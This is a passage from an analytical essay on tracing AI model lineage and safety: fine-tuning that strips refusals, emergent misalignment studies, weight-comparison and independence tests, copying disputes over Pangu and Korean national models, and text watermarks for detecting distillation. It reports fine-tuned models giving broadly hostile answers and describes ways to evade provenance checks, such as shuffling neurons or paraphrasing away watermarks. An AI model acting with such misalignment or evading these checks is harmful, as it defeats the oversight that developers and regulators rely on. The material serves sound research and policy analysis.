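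A different approach is to keep dangerous material out of the original training data, so that a fine-tuner has less to unlock. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) built models this way and attacked them with more fine-tuning than it found in any earlier study. The models appeared to withstand it. This is the most encouraging result so far, but it comes from the people who built the defence, and earlier defences appeared to work better when their inventors tested them than when others did.

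Filtering also has limits that more testing would not remove. It works better for specialised knowledge, such as how to make a particular weapon, than for hacking, which uses the same programming skills that customers want. And a fine-tuner can put the missing knowledge back. Experiments by Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest that a stronger model's harmless-looking answers may be enough to do this.

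A hobbyist who wants to keep the safeguards is much easier to help. *SafeTune* (2026) is a set of programs for measuring how far fine-tuning has weakened a model's safety and then repairing it. Its developers don't yet know whether the repairs last through further fine-tuning, or whether they work on someone else's model when the training records are missing. Repeated fine-tuning and missing records are both common on Hugging Face. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) offers a patch that needs no further training. It describes how organisations that reuse public fine-tunes must choose whether to deploy, block or patch a model without fully knowing how it was trained.

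### Emergent misalignment

A model that has lost its refusals does harm when someone asks it to. Fine-tuning can also produce a model that gives harmful or hostile answers to ordinary questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, because training on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure computer code, leads to bad behaviour on subjects that were not in the examples.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) uses Llama 3.3 70B to reproduce a finding it credits to Betley and colleagues. The researchers fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice and then asked it open-ended questions. The share of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7 per cent, and the model's score on a test of honesty fell from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. Adjusting the model's internal activity while it answered reduced the misaligned share to between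 21 and 24 per cent, still far above the parent model's zero.

According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the effect appears across model families, sizes and training methods, including the smallest adapters, and researchers still disagree about why training on such narrow data changes behaviour so broadly. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) offers one explanation, which is that the training strengthens a pattern of activity already present in the parent model. In its experiments, 27.7 per cent of 2,100 answers were broadly misaligned. The rate fell to zero when the researchers blocked that pattern throughout fine-tuning, but was 27.5 per cent when they blocked a random pattern of the same size.

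If that explanation is right, the parent contains some information about how its derivatives might go wrong. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this. They recorded a model's internal activity as it read each test question, before any narrow fine-tuning, and could predict from it how well aligned the fine-tuned model's answer would be. This could help a tester choose questions, but it would not show whether a particular hobbyist's data will cause the problem, since that depends on the data.

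The researchers deliberately chose bad data for these experiments, so the results don't show how often the problem occurs among public fine-tunes. They do show that a model can give no misaligned answers on a test while a model fine-tuned from it gives them two times in five. A student model can also pick up a teacher model's traits from data unrelated to those traits, which is called subliminal learning, so reading the new training examples is not a complete safeguard.

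### What to test once and what to test again

A safety test of the parent is therefore good evidence of a derivative's abilities but weak evidence of its conduct. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* argues that evaluation does not transfer to derivatives at all. This claim is right about refusals because, as the paper notes, people can remove them with a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars. But it is too strong for abilities, because F's knowledge of how to attack software comes almost entirely from S.

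The parent model's developer could test for dangerous abilities once for the whole family of models, provided that it tests the parent with its refusals removed. If the weights are public, someone will probably remove the refusals anyway, and a test that ends when the model refuses doesn't show whether the model has the ability. The hobbyists can then focus their own tests on what they may have changed.

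| Duty | What one firm could do for the family | What each maker would still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing dangerous abilities | Test the parent without refusals | Test again after heavy training, or after training on a stronger model's answers |
| Testing refusals and conduct | Publish the parent's scores for comparison | Run the same questions on the new model |
| Dealing with backdoors and jailbreaks | Inspect the parent and publish warnings | Check whether a reported problem survives |
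| Reporting incidents | Pass reports on to makers of related models | Report the incident and name the parent |

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* points out that a single score for a fine-tuned model mixes faults it already had with faults the new training introduced. A hobbyist who has the parent model's results on the same questions can see which faults came from his own training. *SafeTune* considers the developer who did the fine-tuning the best placed to measure and repair the damage. Running a fixed set of questions automatically would take him little effort.

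Retesting helps the much larger number of people who damage a model's safeguards without meaning to. It would not stop a person who strips out refusals deliberately, because he already knows what the result will be. To address deliberate removal, a law would have to forbid publishing the model or make the parent's developer plan for such removal, as California's vetoed bill would have done.

Compute is a poor signal of when to retest a model's behavior. Removing GLM-5.3's refusals took Anthropic about 2,200 hours of chip time. If the chips were Nvidia H100s, which perform at most about 10^15 operations a second, the work took no more than 8 × 10^21 operations. That is under a quarter of the lowest fixed threshold in the EU's one-third test, and about one four-hundredth of the threshold for models with systemic risk. By contrast, a company that trained the 32-billion-weight model on another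 6 trillion tokens of Finnish would meet the one-third test, but might change little except how well the model writes Finnish.

Compute is a better guide to changes in ability, since Zhipu saw GLM-5.3's hacking skills grow as it expanded post-training. Distillation is an exception because it can add ability with little compute, as the models distilled from R1 showed. A rule that used compute to decide when to repeat ability tests would therefore also have to cover models trained on data from a stronger model.

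## Whether a parent can be identified from the weights

The maker of F can rely on tests of S only if F came from S, and a warning about S is useful only to people who know their model descends from it. If a maker names no parent, or names the wrong one, anyone who has both models' weights can compare them. This works very well when the maker copied the parent's weights.

### Why copying leaves a trace

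Before training starts, software fills a new model with random numbers. Two developers get different random numbers, and training takes them to different final weights even if they use the same design and the same data. A common way to compare two lists of weights, a and b, is their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity of two lists of numbers is 1 if they are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For two random lists of n numbers centred on zero, it typically falls within about 1/√n of zero. A 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix has 16.8 million entries, so the similarity of two unrelated matrices of that size should be within about 0.0002 of zero.

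A fine-tune has weights θ + Δ. Even if Δ were a tenth as long as θ and pointed in an unrelated direction, the fine-tune's similarity to the parent would be 0.995. Merging also leaves a clear trace. If M is an equal average of F and an unrelated model of similar size, its similarity to F is about 0.71. If F makes up a tenth of the average, the similarity is about 0.11, roughly 450 times the typical chance value. Real weights are less random than this calculation assumes, but the margin is very large.

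Someone can defeat a direct comparison of weights by reordering the neurons in one of the models. Neurons are small units that each turn a layer's input into one number, and each layer contains thousands of them. If the person also rearranges the connections to match, the model still gives exactly the same answers. But a position-by-position comparison then pairs each neuron with an unrelated one, and the similarity falls to about zero.

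### HuRef and REEF

HuRef, a method from 2024, multiplies certain weight matrices together before comparing them, so reordering a layer's neurons doesn't affect the comparison. Suppose the matrix U carries signals into the neurons and D carries them out. Reordering the neurons with a permutation matrix P changes U to PU and D to DPᵀ, but the product is still (DPᵀ)(PU) = DU. According to *ImF* (2025), a paper on planted fingerprints, HuRef relies on the direction of a model's weights staying stable after the original training run.

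*REEF* (2024) compares what happens inside the models as they read. The tester feeds the same statements to both and records each model's internal activity at the last token. For 200 statements, this gives each model a 200-by-200 table, K or L, of how similar its activity is for every pair of statements. In its simplest form, the score, called centred kernel alignment, is the cosine similarity of the two tables:

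CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

Reordering neurons does not change the tables, and the two models can have different numbers of neurons.

*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) tested HuRef and REEF on 48 modified models descended from six base families. Both picked the right base every time, as did the paper's own method, which uses the internal activity connected with refusing harmful requests. Because all three methods got every model right, the test doesn't show which is best. It also reveals little about how often they would name a parent wrongly, because they only had to pick the closest of six families, and even a model from none of them has a closest match.

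REEF made more mistakes in a harder test. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reran it on 22 suspect models and left other members of the same families among the candidates. REEF ranked the true parent first for 15 suspects and in the top three for 21. A true pair scored higher than a false one 95 to 97 per cent of the time, depending on which false pairs the researchers included. That is accurate enough to guide an investigation, but not to justify a penalty.

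### A test with a known false positive rate

HuRef and REEF give a similarity score, so someone has to choose the score above which two models count as related. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that gives a p-value instead. Its null hypothesis is that the two models' weights are statistically independent, as they are when each model started from its own random weights. The p-value is the probability of a match at least as close as the one observed if that hypothesis is true.

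The simplest version turns the reordering problem into a tool. The tester makes 99 copies of model A with the neurons shuffled at random and measures how close each copy is to model B. If A and B are independent, A's real order has no special connection with B's, so the real A is equally likely to take any rank among the 100. If k shuffled copies are at least as close to B as the real A is, then

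p = (1 + k) / 100

so the smallest possible result is 0.01. Getting a much smaller one this way would take an impractical number of copies. The main version therefore works differently:

1. In each layer, pair every neuron in A with a neuron in B so that the total similarity of the pairs is as high as possible.
2. Check whether paired neurons sit in the same positions, using Spearman's rank correlation, r = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (h(h² − 1)), where h is the number of neurons and dᵢ is the difference in position within pair i.
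3. Convert r into a p-value for the layer, using the statistic t = r√((h − 2)/(1 − r²)).
4. Combine the p-values of all L layers by comparing −2Σ ln p with a chi-squared distribution with 2L degrees of freedom.

With only ten neurons, a random pairing would match every neuron to its counterpart about once in 3.6 million tries. Zhu and colleagues mainly tested models with 11,008 neurons in each of 32 layers.

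"Independence Tests for Language Models" uses models' weights to test whether they were trained independently. It examined 21 public models with the same design as Meta's Llama 7B, which make 210 pairs, and the test identified all 69 related pairs. In the reported comparisons with Llama 2, every related model had a p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, the smallest number the software could represent, while unrelated models had p-values between 0.16 and 0.88. Comparing the models' output probabilities was much less reliable. By that measure, CodeLlama, which descends from Llama 2, differed from it more than the separately trained original Llama did.

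The researchers also trained two models on the same data with the same method, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. The tests did not identify the models as related, so similar training alone does not produce a false positive.

An investigator can choose the false positive rate in advance. Hugging Face's roughly 442,000 text-generation models make about 98 billion pairs. If the test could compare them all and flagged only pairs with p-values below one in a trillion, the chance of any false accusation would be about one in ten. This guarantee requires that at least one model in each pair was trained by a method that treats all neurons alike, as standard methods do. P's developer could therefore test a stranger's model without trusting the stranger's account of how it was made.

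### Heavy training, pruning and disguise

The guarantee limits the risk of wrongly identifying two models as related, but not the risk of failing to detect related models. Someone can defeat the main test by shuffling the neurons of a derived model. Zhu and colleagues also found ways to alter a model so that HuRef fails to detect its parent.

They designed a more robust test to deal with this. In the layers they studied, each neuron combines two signals, and the tester pairs the neurons of A and B twice, once by each signal. Shuffling the neurons moves both signals together, so the two pairings still agree for related models. This version has no mathematical guarantee, but its results for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as proper p-values would be. The results for every related pair were almost zero.

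| Change to the derivative | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on 750 billion tokens | Llemma, from Llama 2 | p below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ |
| One layer replaced with a wider one and retrained from scratch | Vicuna 1.5, from Llama 2 | p below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ when the first layer was replaced, and similar results for the other 31 |
| Fine-tuning of an older design, GPT-2 | GPT2_PMC | p of 3 × 10⁻⁶¹ |
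| Pruning (removal of layers and neurons) | Llama 3.2 3B, from Llama 3.1 8B | The test matched individual layers to their originals, at p below 10⁻⁴ |

Llemma's extra training came to 37.5 per cent of the tokens used for Llama 2. That total includes the training of CodeLlama, the fine-tune of Llama 2 that Llemma started from. A single developer who did that much training would count as a new provider under the European Commission's one-third test, yet the evidence of Llemma's descent from Llama 2 was still overwhelming. Regulators could easily prove descent in cases where it no longer matters under the EU's rules.

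The method in *Witness Overlap* could usually identify a model's family even after merging. Deliberate disguise is harder to assess because, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can list every change that leaves a model's answers intact. They describe the opponent they simulated as only "somewhat strong". A determined engineer may find a change they did not test, though most hobbyists who leave out a parent's name are unlikely to make that effort.

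The independence tests also can't distinguish a parent from a sibling. Two fine-tunes of Llama 2 are related, but neither comes from the other. *Witness Overlap* describes a way to determine which model came from which when other models from the same family are available for reference. A law that imposed duties on the maker of a derivative would require knowing both whether two models are related and which one came from the other.

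### Pangu and Qwen

In the two best-known disputes over copied weights, the accusers used much weaker methods than these. Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub claiming that Huawei had built the model by "upcycling" Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Upcycling means copying an ordinary model's layers and training further to turn it into a mixture of experts (MoE), a design in which only some parts of each layer process a given token.

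*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) compared Pangu with Qwen2.5-14B by measuring how widely the weights are spread in four attention matrices, the parts of a layer that relate tokens to one another. For each kind of matrix, it calculated the standard deviation of the weights in every layer, then correlated the two models' sequences. The average correlation was 0.927, while most pairs among the 12 models in the paper's wider comparison fell between 0.3 and 0.7. The known derivatives it checked, including a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had upcycled from an older Qwen model, had kept their parents' patterns.

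That is suggestive but well short of proof. The method reduces millions of weights to one number per layer, and Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers. A correlation of 0.5 was normal between unrelated models, evidently because they follow similar trends from the first layer to the last. With 48 points, a standard significance test gives that correlation a p-value of about 0.0003, so the test would wrongly classify many unrelated pairs as related. Within the Qwen family, correlations ran as high as 0.9, which suggests that similar training methods can produce nearly the same result as copying. Both models' weights were public, and matching their neurons, as Zhu and colleagues had done five months earlier, would have been a far better test.

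Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim on 5 July, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and had important innovations of its own, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). Huawei also said it had used other open-source code in line with the relevant standards, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Someone then deleted the analysis from GitHub, as The Decoder reported, though copies survived.

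No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the dispute. Alibaba had released Qwen2.5-14B under Apache 2.0, so Huawei could lawfully have built on it as long as it kept the notices. The dispute was mainly about whether Huawei had told the truth.

### South Korea's national model programme

Six months later, a similar accusation put public money at risk. South Korea's science ministry was running a contest to develop a national AI model, with a budget of about $350 million according to *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026). The ministry chose five teams in August 2025, gave them chips, data or money, and planned to eliminate one about every six months until two remained. According to Digital Today, the ministry's notice required an independent model, one that a Korean team had designed and trained itself from scratch, and ruled out fine-tunes of foreign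 models.

On 1 January 2026 Ko Seok-hyun, head of the start-up Sionic AI, claimed that Solar Open 100B, a model from a team led by Upstage, was derived from GLM-4.5-Air by the Chinese company Zhipu. The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that Ko had found 96.8 per cent similarity between the two models' LayerNorm weights, which scale the signals passing between parts of a model. The next day Upstage held a public session and disclosed Solar's full training record. Its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, argued that LayerNorm weights look alike in any model. Ko apologised on 3 January for going public before checking the claim further.

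Kim was right about the measurement. LayerNorm weights are nearly all positive and start at the same value, so they share a large average. The lists (0.4, 0.5, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.5, 0.4) have a cosine similarity of 0.95, even though one rises as the other falls. Subtracting each list's average first gives the ordinary correlation, which is −1.

Ko's company, Sionic AI, later published a reanalysis along these lines, *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*. For comparison, it added INTELLECT-3, which is a known fine-tune of GLM-4.5-Air, and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE, which is unrelated.

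| Pair | Cosine similarity | Correlation after subtracting averages |
|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi and Solar | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and GLM | 0.99 | 0.02 |

By the original measure, Microsoft's model resembled GLM more than Solar did. A single comparison with an unrelated model would have stopped Ko from posting the accusation. Sionic AI also pointed out that LayerNorm weights make up less than 0.0002 per cent of a model of that size and cannot by themselves establish whether it was derived from another model. It recommended HuRef and REEF for further work.

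Another team, Naver Cloud, did have copied weights in its model. The model handled images and sound through encoders, separate networks that convert them into numbers the language model can use. Lee (2026) reports in *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* that an analysis found Naver's vision encoder 99.51 per cent similar to one from Alibaba's Qwen, and that Naver admitted using Alibaba's encoder.

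The ministry announced its decision on 15 January, after ten outside experts had read every team's technical report and training logs. Naver Cloud had scored well enough to advance, but the ministry eliminated it for failing the independence requirement. Teams could use open-source designs, but had to reset the weights and train them again. An official said Naver had stated in its own technical report that it used an existing open model's encoder weights unchanged, according to the ministry briefing translated in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project as Naver Cloud Fails* (2026). The ministry found that the other teams, including Upstage, met the requirement. There were complaints about how Upstage and SK Telecom had credited their sources, but the ministry treated these as an ethical matter that did not affect whether the teams passed.

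Naver argued that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed part was small. The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026) reports that the ministry did not consider this explanation because it arrived after the evaluation had begun. Kan and colleagues think the rules were unclear at first, and that the government decided only after the teams had submitted their models that even secondary components had to be trained from new weights. The ministry, however, had said at its January briefing that the project guidelines and information sessions explained the requirement. Naver accepted the decision and did not try to re-enter, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026).

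The ministry promised clearer rules. In July, *독파모 2차 평가 초읽기···정예팀 4곳의 막판 '필승 전략'* (유, 2026) reported that the ministry planned to grade how far each team had trained its model from scratch in the second round. Upstage passed that round in August, according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026).

Similarity scores started both Korean disputes, but officials used documents to settle them. A funding body can require training logs as a condition of funding, and logs can show what a comparison of weights cannot, such as where the data came from. A regulator dealing with an anonymous hobbyist or a company abroad may have only the published weights.

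### What a comparison of weights can settle

That file is enough to test the link between S and F. Both sets of weights are public, so Hugging Face, a regulator or a volunteer could run the test and get a reliable answer, unless F's maker had taken unusual care to disguise the model.

A parent is harder to identify when a model's weights are closed. Cursor kept the weights of Composer 2 private, and outsiders learned that it came from Kimi only because a model name leaked. A regulator with the power to inspect could have an auditor compare two closed models and publish only the p-value. If one of the models is public, the owner of the closed one can run the test alone, but everyone else has to trust the owner's report.

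None of this helps show that S came from P, because S contains none of P's weights. Zhu and colleagues count a student that started from random weights as independent of its teacher, even if it learned only from the teacher's answers. Their test did link DistilGPT-2 to GPT-2, the model it was distilled from, but its makers had built it from some of GPT-2's layers. If P's developer accused the second firm of distillation, the firm could publish a test accurately showing that S and P have independent weights, but this would not refute the accusation.

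## Whether a parent can be identified from outputs

To show that S came from P, P's developer has to look for traces of P in S's outputs. Because the firm published S, the developer can see the probability S assigns to every possible next token. If a distilled model stays closed, an investigator has only its text. Either way, the traces are easier to find if the developer watermarked P's answers before anyone collected them.

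### How a text watermark works

The best-known text watermark uses a "green list". *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to 2023 work by Kirchenbauer and others. Before the model writes each token, software combines the previous few tokens with a secret key and uses the result to put a share γ of the vocabulary on the green list. It then adds a small bonus to the score of every green token, so the text contains more green tokens than it otherwise would. The list changes at each position, so a reader sees no pattern.

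Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count. If g of the T tokens in a text are green, the test is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which the count of green tokens exceeds the number expected by chance. With γ = 0.25, the expected count in a text of 10,000 tokens is about 2,500, with a standard deviation of about 43. If 2,700 are green, z is about 4.6, and a value that high would occur by chance in about two texts in a million. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the same 27 per cent share gives a z of about 1.5, which would be reached by chance in about 7 texts in 100.

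Some newer watermarks give no bonus to any token. A language model normally settles its choice among likely tokens with a random number, and these methods take that number from the key. In the version that Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, build on, the key gives each candidate token v a number Rᵥ between 0 and 1, and the software picks the token with the largest value of

Rᵥ^(1/pᵥ)

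where pᵥ is the model's own probability for that token. Suppose "grey" has a probability of 0.6 and "overcast" 0.4, and the key gives them 0.5 and 0.7. Their values are 0.32 and 0.41, so the software writes "overcast". Over many contexts "grey" still wins 60 per cent of the time, but the winning tokens tend to have high key numbers, and a detector can add those up. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a method from the same family, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text.

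### What a student picks up from marked text

A student trained on watermarked answers learns some of the teacher's preferences for green tokens, a trace researchers call radioactivity. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that this trace could be reliable evidence. They had a Llama 2 chat model write 100,000 watermarked instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens, then fine-tuned an older Llama model on mixtures of watermarked and ordinary text. With access to the student's weights, they could detect the watermark at a p-value below 10⁻⁵ when only 5 per cent of the training text carried it.

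Counting green tokens in the student's ordinary writing works badly because each green list depends on the tokens before it, and a student learns the list only for sequences that appeared in its training data. Sander and colleagues therefore fed watermarked text through the student and scored its prediction at each position. They also counted each sequence only once and left out those already in the prompt. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) gives one reason for this exclusion. Models copy from their prompts, so a model may repeat a green phrase even if it never trained on watermarked text.

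Account records make the test much stronger. The p-value fell below 10⁻³⁰ when a tenth of the answers the teacher's owner had kept were in the student's training data, and was about 10⁻⁶ when only a thousandth were. Working out which accounts belonged to the second firm would therefore help P's developer a lot.

A watermark is also harder to detect in a student's outputs when it depends on more previous tokens. Pan and colleagues trained a student on 200,000 watermarked questions and answers, then tested a million tokens of its output for the watermark. When the green lists depended on the two previous tokens, the typical p-value was about 10⁻²³. With three, it was 0.14, which is not significant evidence of a watermark. The SynthID-Text watermark was already undetectable with two. Anthropic says only that Claude's watermark uses "a few words that come before".

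Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, found a way to recover fainter traces from text alone. Their test has four steps:

1. Ask the suspect model 1,900 questions on one subject and keep the first 512 tokens of each answer, about a million tokens in all.
2. Calculate how the weights of a small, unrelated model would have to change to make those answers more likely, and average the changes.
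3. Do the same for the teacher's answers under the real key, and again under 999 decoy keys that the teacher's owner never used to mark its answers.
4. Remove the changes that answers from unmarked models also produce, then rank the 1,000 keys by how closely their remaining changes match the suspect's.

If the suspect model learned nothing from the teacher's marked text, the real key is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so first place has a p-value of 0.001. Chang and colleagues tested this method on 1,200 student models of 24 designs, all distilled from one teacher on mathematics, and compared it with the earlier method of counting favoured tokens.

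| Watermark window | New test, 1% false positives | Token counting, 1% | New test, 0.1% false positives | Token counting, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 86% detected | 52% | 79% | 29% |
| Middle | 78% | 29% | 66% | 12% |
| Longest | 65% | 7% | 45% | 1% |

Most of the student models that the detection method missed had failed to learn the mathematics. The method also worked with SynthID-Text, finding 96 per cent of student models at the longest window and a 1 per cent false positive rate.

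Mixed data is a bigger problem. At the longest window, the new test did no better than chance when 10 per cent or less of the training answers carried the watermark, and it detected nine in ten student models only when about 75 per cent did. A lab that uses a rival's answers as one source among many could easily fall below that share. The tester must also guess the subject of the training data. At the shortest window and a 1 per cent false positive rate, the test detected all 100 student models trained on mathematics when it used questions like those in the training data, but 14 with school word problems, 5 with programming questions and 1 with general chat.

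The effect of further training on the trace depends on the type of training. Reinforcement learning left the trace easy to find, as did rounding the weights to 8 bits. Ordinary training on unmarked reasoning examples hid it almost completely from the new test, which detected 1 per cent of students at the shortest window. A test with access to the weights and the original marked answers still detected 82 per cent. Studies by Pan and colleagues and by Chang and colleagues found that paraphrasing the teacher's answers before training can also weaken or remove the trace.

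Publishing S's weights is risky for the second firm because P's developer can then use the stronger test. A firm that keeps the weights and sells only access to its distilled model is much harder to catch.

A model's grades can carry a mark, just as its text can. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), a teacher model only scored the student's answers, but the student still picked up recognisable habits in how it solved problems and presented answers. These habits followed a code the researchers had chosen and remained detectable after further training. If DeepSeek used Claude as a grader, as Anthropic alleges, a mark like this could have left evidence.

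A watermark in S shows that P's text reached S's training data, but not how. The second firm might have used false accounts, bought a dataset, or collected answers that customers had posted online. Anthropic says Claude's watermark identifies no user or organisation, so it can't be used to distinguish these cases. F might also carry the watermark, even though the hobbyist never used P.

### Evidence that needs no watermark

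A developer can plant a secret response in a model, such as a random string of 40 binary digits that appears only after a certain prompt. An unrelated model would have about one chance in a trillion of producing the same string, so a single query could identify the parent. This works best for fine-tunes, which start with the parent's weights. A distilled model will learn the response only if it appears in the answers collected to train it, and the distiller may notice and delete it. The parent's developer could insert such strings into answers to accounts it suspects of distillation, but a wrongly suspected customer would get a corrupted answer.

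Open-weight developers have a further difficulty with watermarking, because whoever runs the model controls how it picks tokens and can leave out the watermarking software. *OpenMarkX* (2025) addresses this by training the watermark into the weights. In tests on unmarked text, its detector wrongly flagged 1.06 per cent of human passages and 0.82 per cent of passages from a Qwen model.

Comparing two models' answers over many prompts is an easy but unreliable way to identify a parent. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) trained Qwen and Llama students on a teacher's answers and found that they became more similar to the teacher and harder for software to tell apart from it. But an accuser has to infer distillation from similarity, and models can be similar for other reasons. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi,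 Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained separately on similar data can behave more alike than a parent and its real derivative.

Kuditipudi and colleagues propose a sounder test based on the order of the parent's training data. A model retains recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones, so it tends to assign them higher probabilities. Because developers usually shuffle the data, an unrelated model should not show this pattern. The tester runs extracts from the parent's training data through the suspected model, measures the probability it assigns to each, and correlates these probabilities with the extracts' order. Five million tokens make 78,125 extracts of 64 tokens, enough for a correlation of 0.02 to have a p-value of about one in 100 million.

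Tests of the method covered more than 40 fine-tunes of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo, using 100,000 tokens of queries for Pythia and 5 million for OLMo. The p-value was around 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases. The results also suggested that a widely used Pythia model had been trained on a different version of its dataset from the one in its documentation. Moonshot could in principle have used this method on Composer 2, whose weights Cursor kept private, if Moonshot had a record of the order of its training data and could send Composer 2 the extracts. But S was trained only on P's answers, not on P's training data, so there is little reason to expect the test to work on S.

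*Leave It to the Experts* (2025) presents a method for detecting distillation without a watermark. The method trains a small mixture-of-experts model to imitate each suspect and another to imitate the teacher, then compares which parts of the imitations handle which inputs. It correctly classified every model in a test with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher and versions of one small open model as students. This result is promising, but it comes from very few models. Even if a test makes no mistakes on 100 unrelated models, its false positive rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million results without a false positive.

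The most popular evidence online is a screenshot of a Chinese model calling itself Claude or ChatGPT. This is weak evidence, because the web is full of chatbot conversations, and a model trained on enough of them may give the most common name when asked what it is. Whoever hosts the model can also change its answer with a hidden instruction. If, for example, 60 per cent of models distilled from Claude sometimes gave Claude's name, but so did 20 per cent of other models, a screenshot would only triple the odds that a model was distilled from Claude. A model that gives its own name is even weaker evidence against distillation, since a developer can teach it that name with a few examples.

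### Defences and what they cost users

Watermarking is of little use to a developer if customers dislike the watermarked answers. In *TextSeal*, Sander and colleagues had people make 6,000 comparisons of watermarked and ordinary answers in five languages, and found no perceptible difference in quality. The watermark added at most 0.3 per cent to the time spent choosing tokens. Anthropic reports no effect on quality in its own tests of Claude. Like Google, it uses a method that changes only the source of randomness.

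Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, objects to any such change in word choice, however slight, and argues that a writing tool must not give up "an iota of clarity" to hide clues about where text came from. This is a fair demand, but a method like Anthropic's mostly replaces one random choice with another. The objection is stronger against green lists, which make the model use some words more often than it otherwise would. Pure key-based selection also has a visible drawback because it always gives the same answer to the same prompt. *TextSeal* avoids this by switching at random between two keys.

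Stronger marks tend to cost more. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, try to get more evidence for a given loss of quality. Their software predicts what a student would learn, using a stand-in model, and changes the score of each token t in proportion to

qₜ(1 − L) if t is green, and −qₜL if it is not

where qₜ is the stand-in's probability for the token and L is the total probability of all green tokens. If L is 0.6, a green token with a probability of 0.5 gets a bonus of 0.2, while one with a probability of 0.001 gets 0.0004. The software thus spends its influence on words a student is likely to use. At the same accuracy on school mathematics, this lowered the p-value in one comparison from 0.09 to 0.01. That's a real improvement, but a 1 per cent false positive rate is still far too high for searching through public models.

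Xu and colleagues adapted their method from antidistillation sampling, which alters a teacher's answers so that students learn less from them. Paying customers get the altered answers too. Hiding the model's reasoning also disadvantages customers, because they are less likely to spot a mistake when they can't see the working.

### The Treasury secretary's claim

On 21 July 2026, Scott Bessent told Fox Business that the government was finding "watermarks of our US large language models on many of the Chinese models" (The Standard, *US watermarks found on Chinese AI models Bessent tells Fox Business*). According to MeriTalk, he also said the administration "will look into" whether Chinese models had been distilled from American ones, so the reported watermarks seem to be the start of an inquiry.

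In the remarks news outlets quoted, Bessent didn't name a model, a watermark or a test. Now Finance's *AI丨美將調查華涉蒸餾美模型 貝桑:或制裁中國* reported his claim alongside a denial from Huang Zhenxin, the head of Moonshot's enterprise business, who credited Kimi K3's progress to an original design. Other evidence against Moonshot, such as Anthropic's account records, doesn't depend on watermarks. In Global Times' *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026), Chinese experts dismissed the American accusations as groundless.

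Claude's announced watermark was not in the answers that Moonshot allegedly collected for K3. On 14 August, four weeks after Moonshot released K3, Anthropic wrote that "future" Claude models would carry a text watermark. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* promises that models launched in the EU on or after 2 August will be marked from launch, and the company was still working on adding the marking to older models.

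Gemini is a better candidate, because Google has watermarked its text with SynthID since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*. But detecting SynthID in a student model is difficult, and Chang and colleagues published their more sensitive test three months after Bessent spoke. The public record doesn't show whether Bessent was referring to SynthID, to private marks that American developers never announced, or, more loosely, to Chinese models that give an American model's name or copy its style.

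Outsiders could not check the claim themselves. K3's weights are public, so anyone can generate a million tokens with it, but only someone with the key can test them for the watermark. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code*, noted in August that Anthropic had not yet published its detection tools. Anthropic's promised service is meant to judge whether Claude helped write a passage, which is easier than finding the faint trace of a watermark in a student model.

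Officials could let others check such a claim without publishing the key by naming the models and giving the key to an independent laboratory. The laboratory would test those models alongside American and European ones, using decoy keys as well as the real one. It should include some models released before the watermark existed, because a positive result on any of them would show that something was wrong with the test. It should also publish how many models it tested, because at a 1 per cent false positive rate, about two out of 200 unrelated models would appear to carry the watermark.

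### When the suspects are everyone

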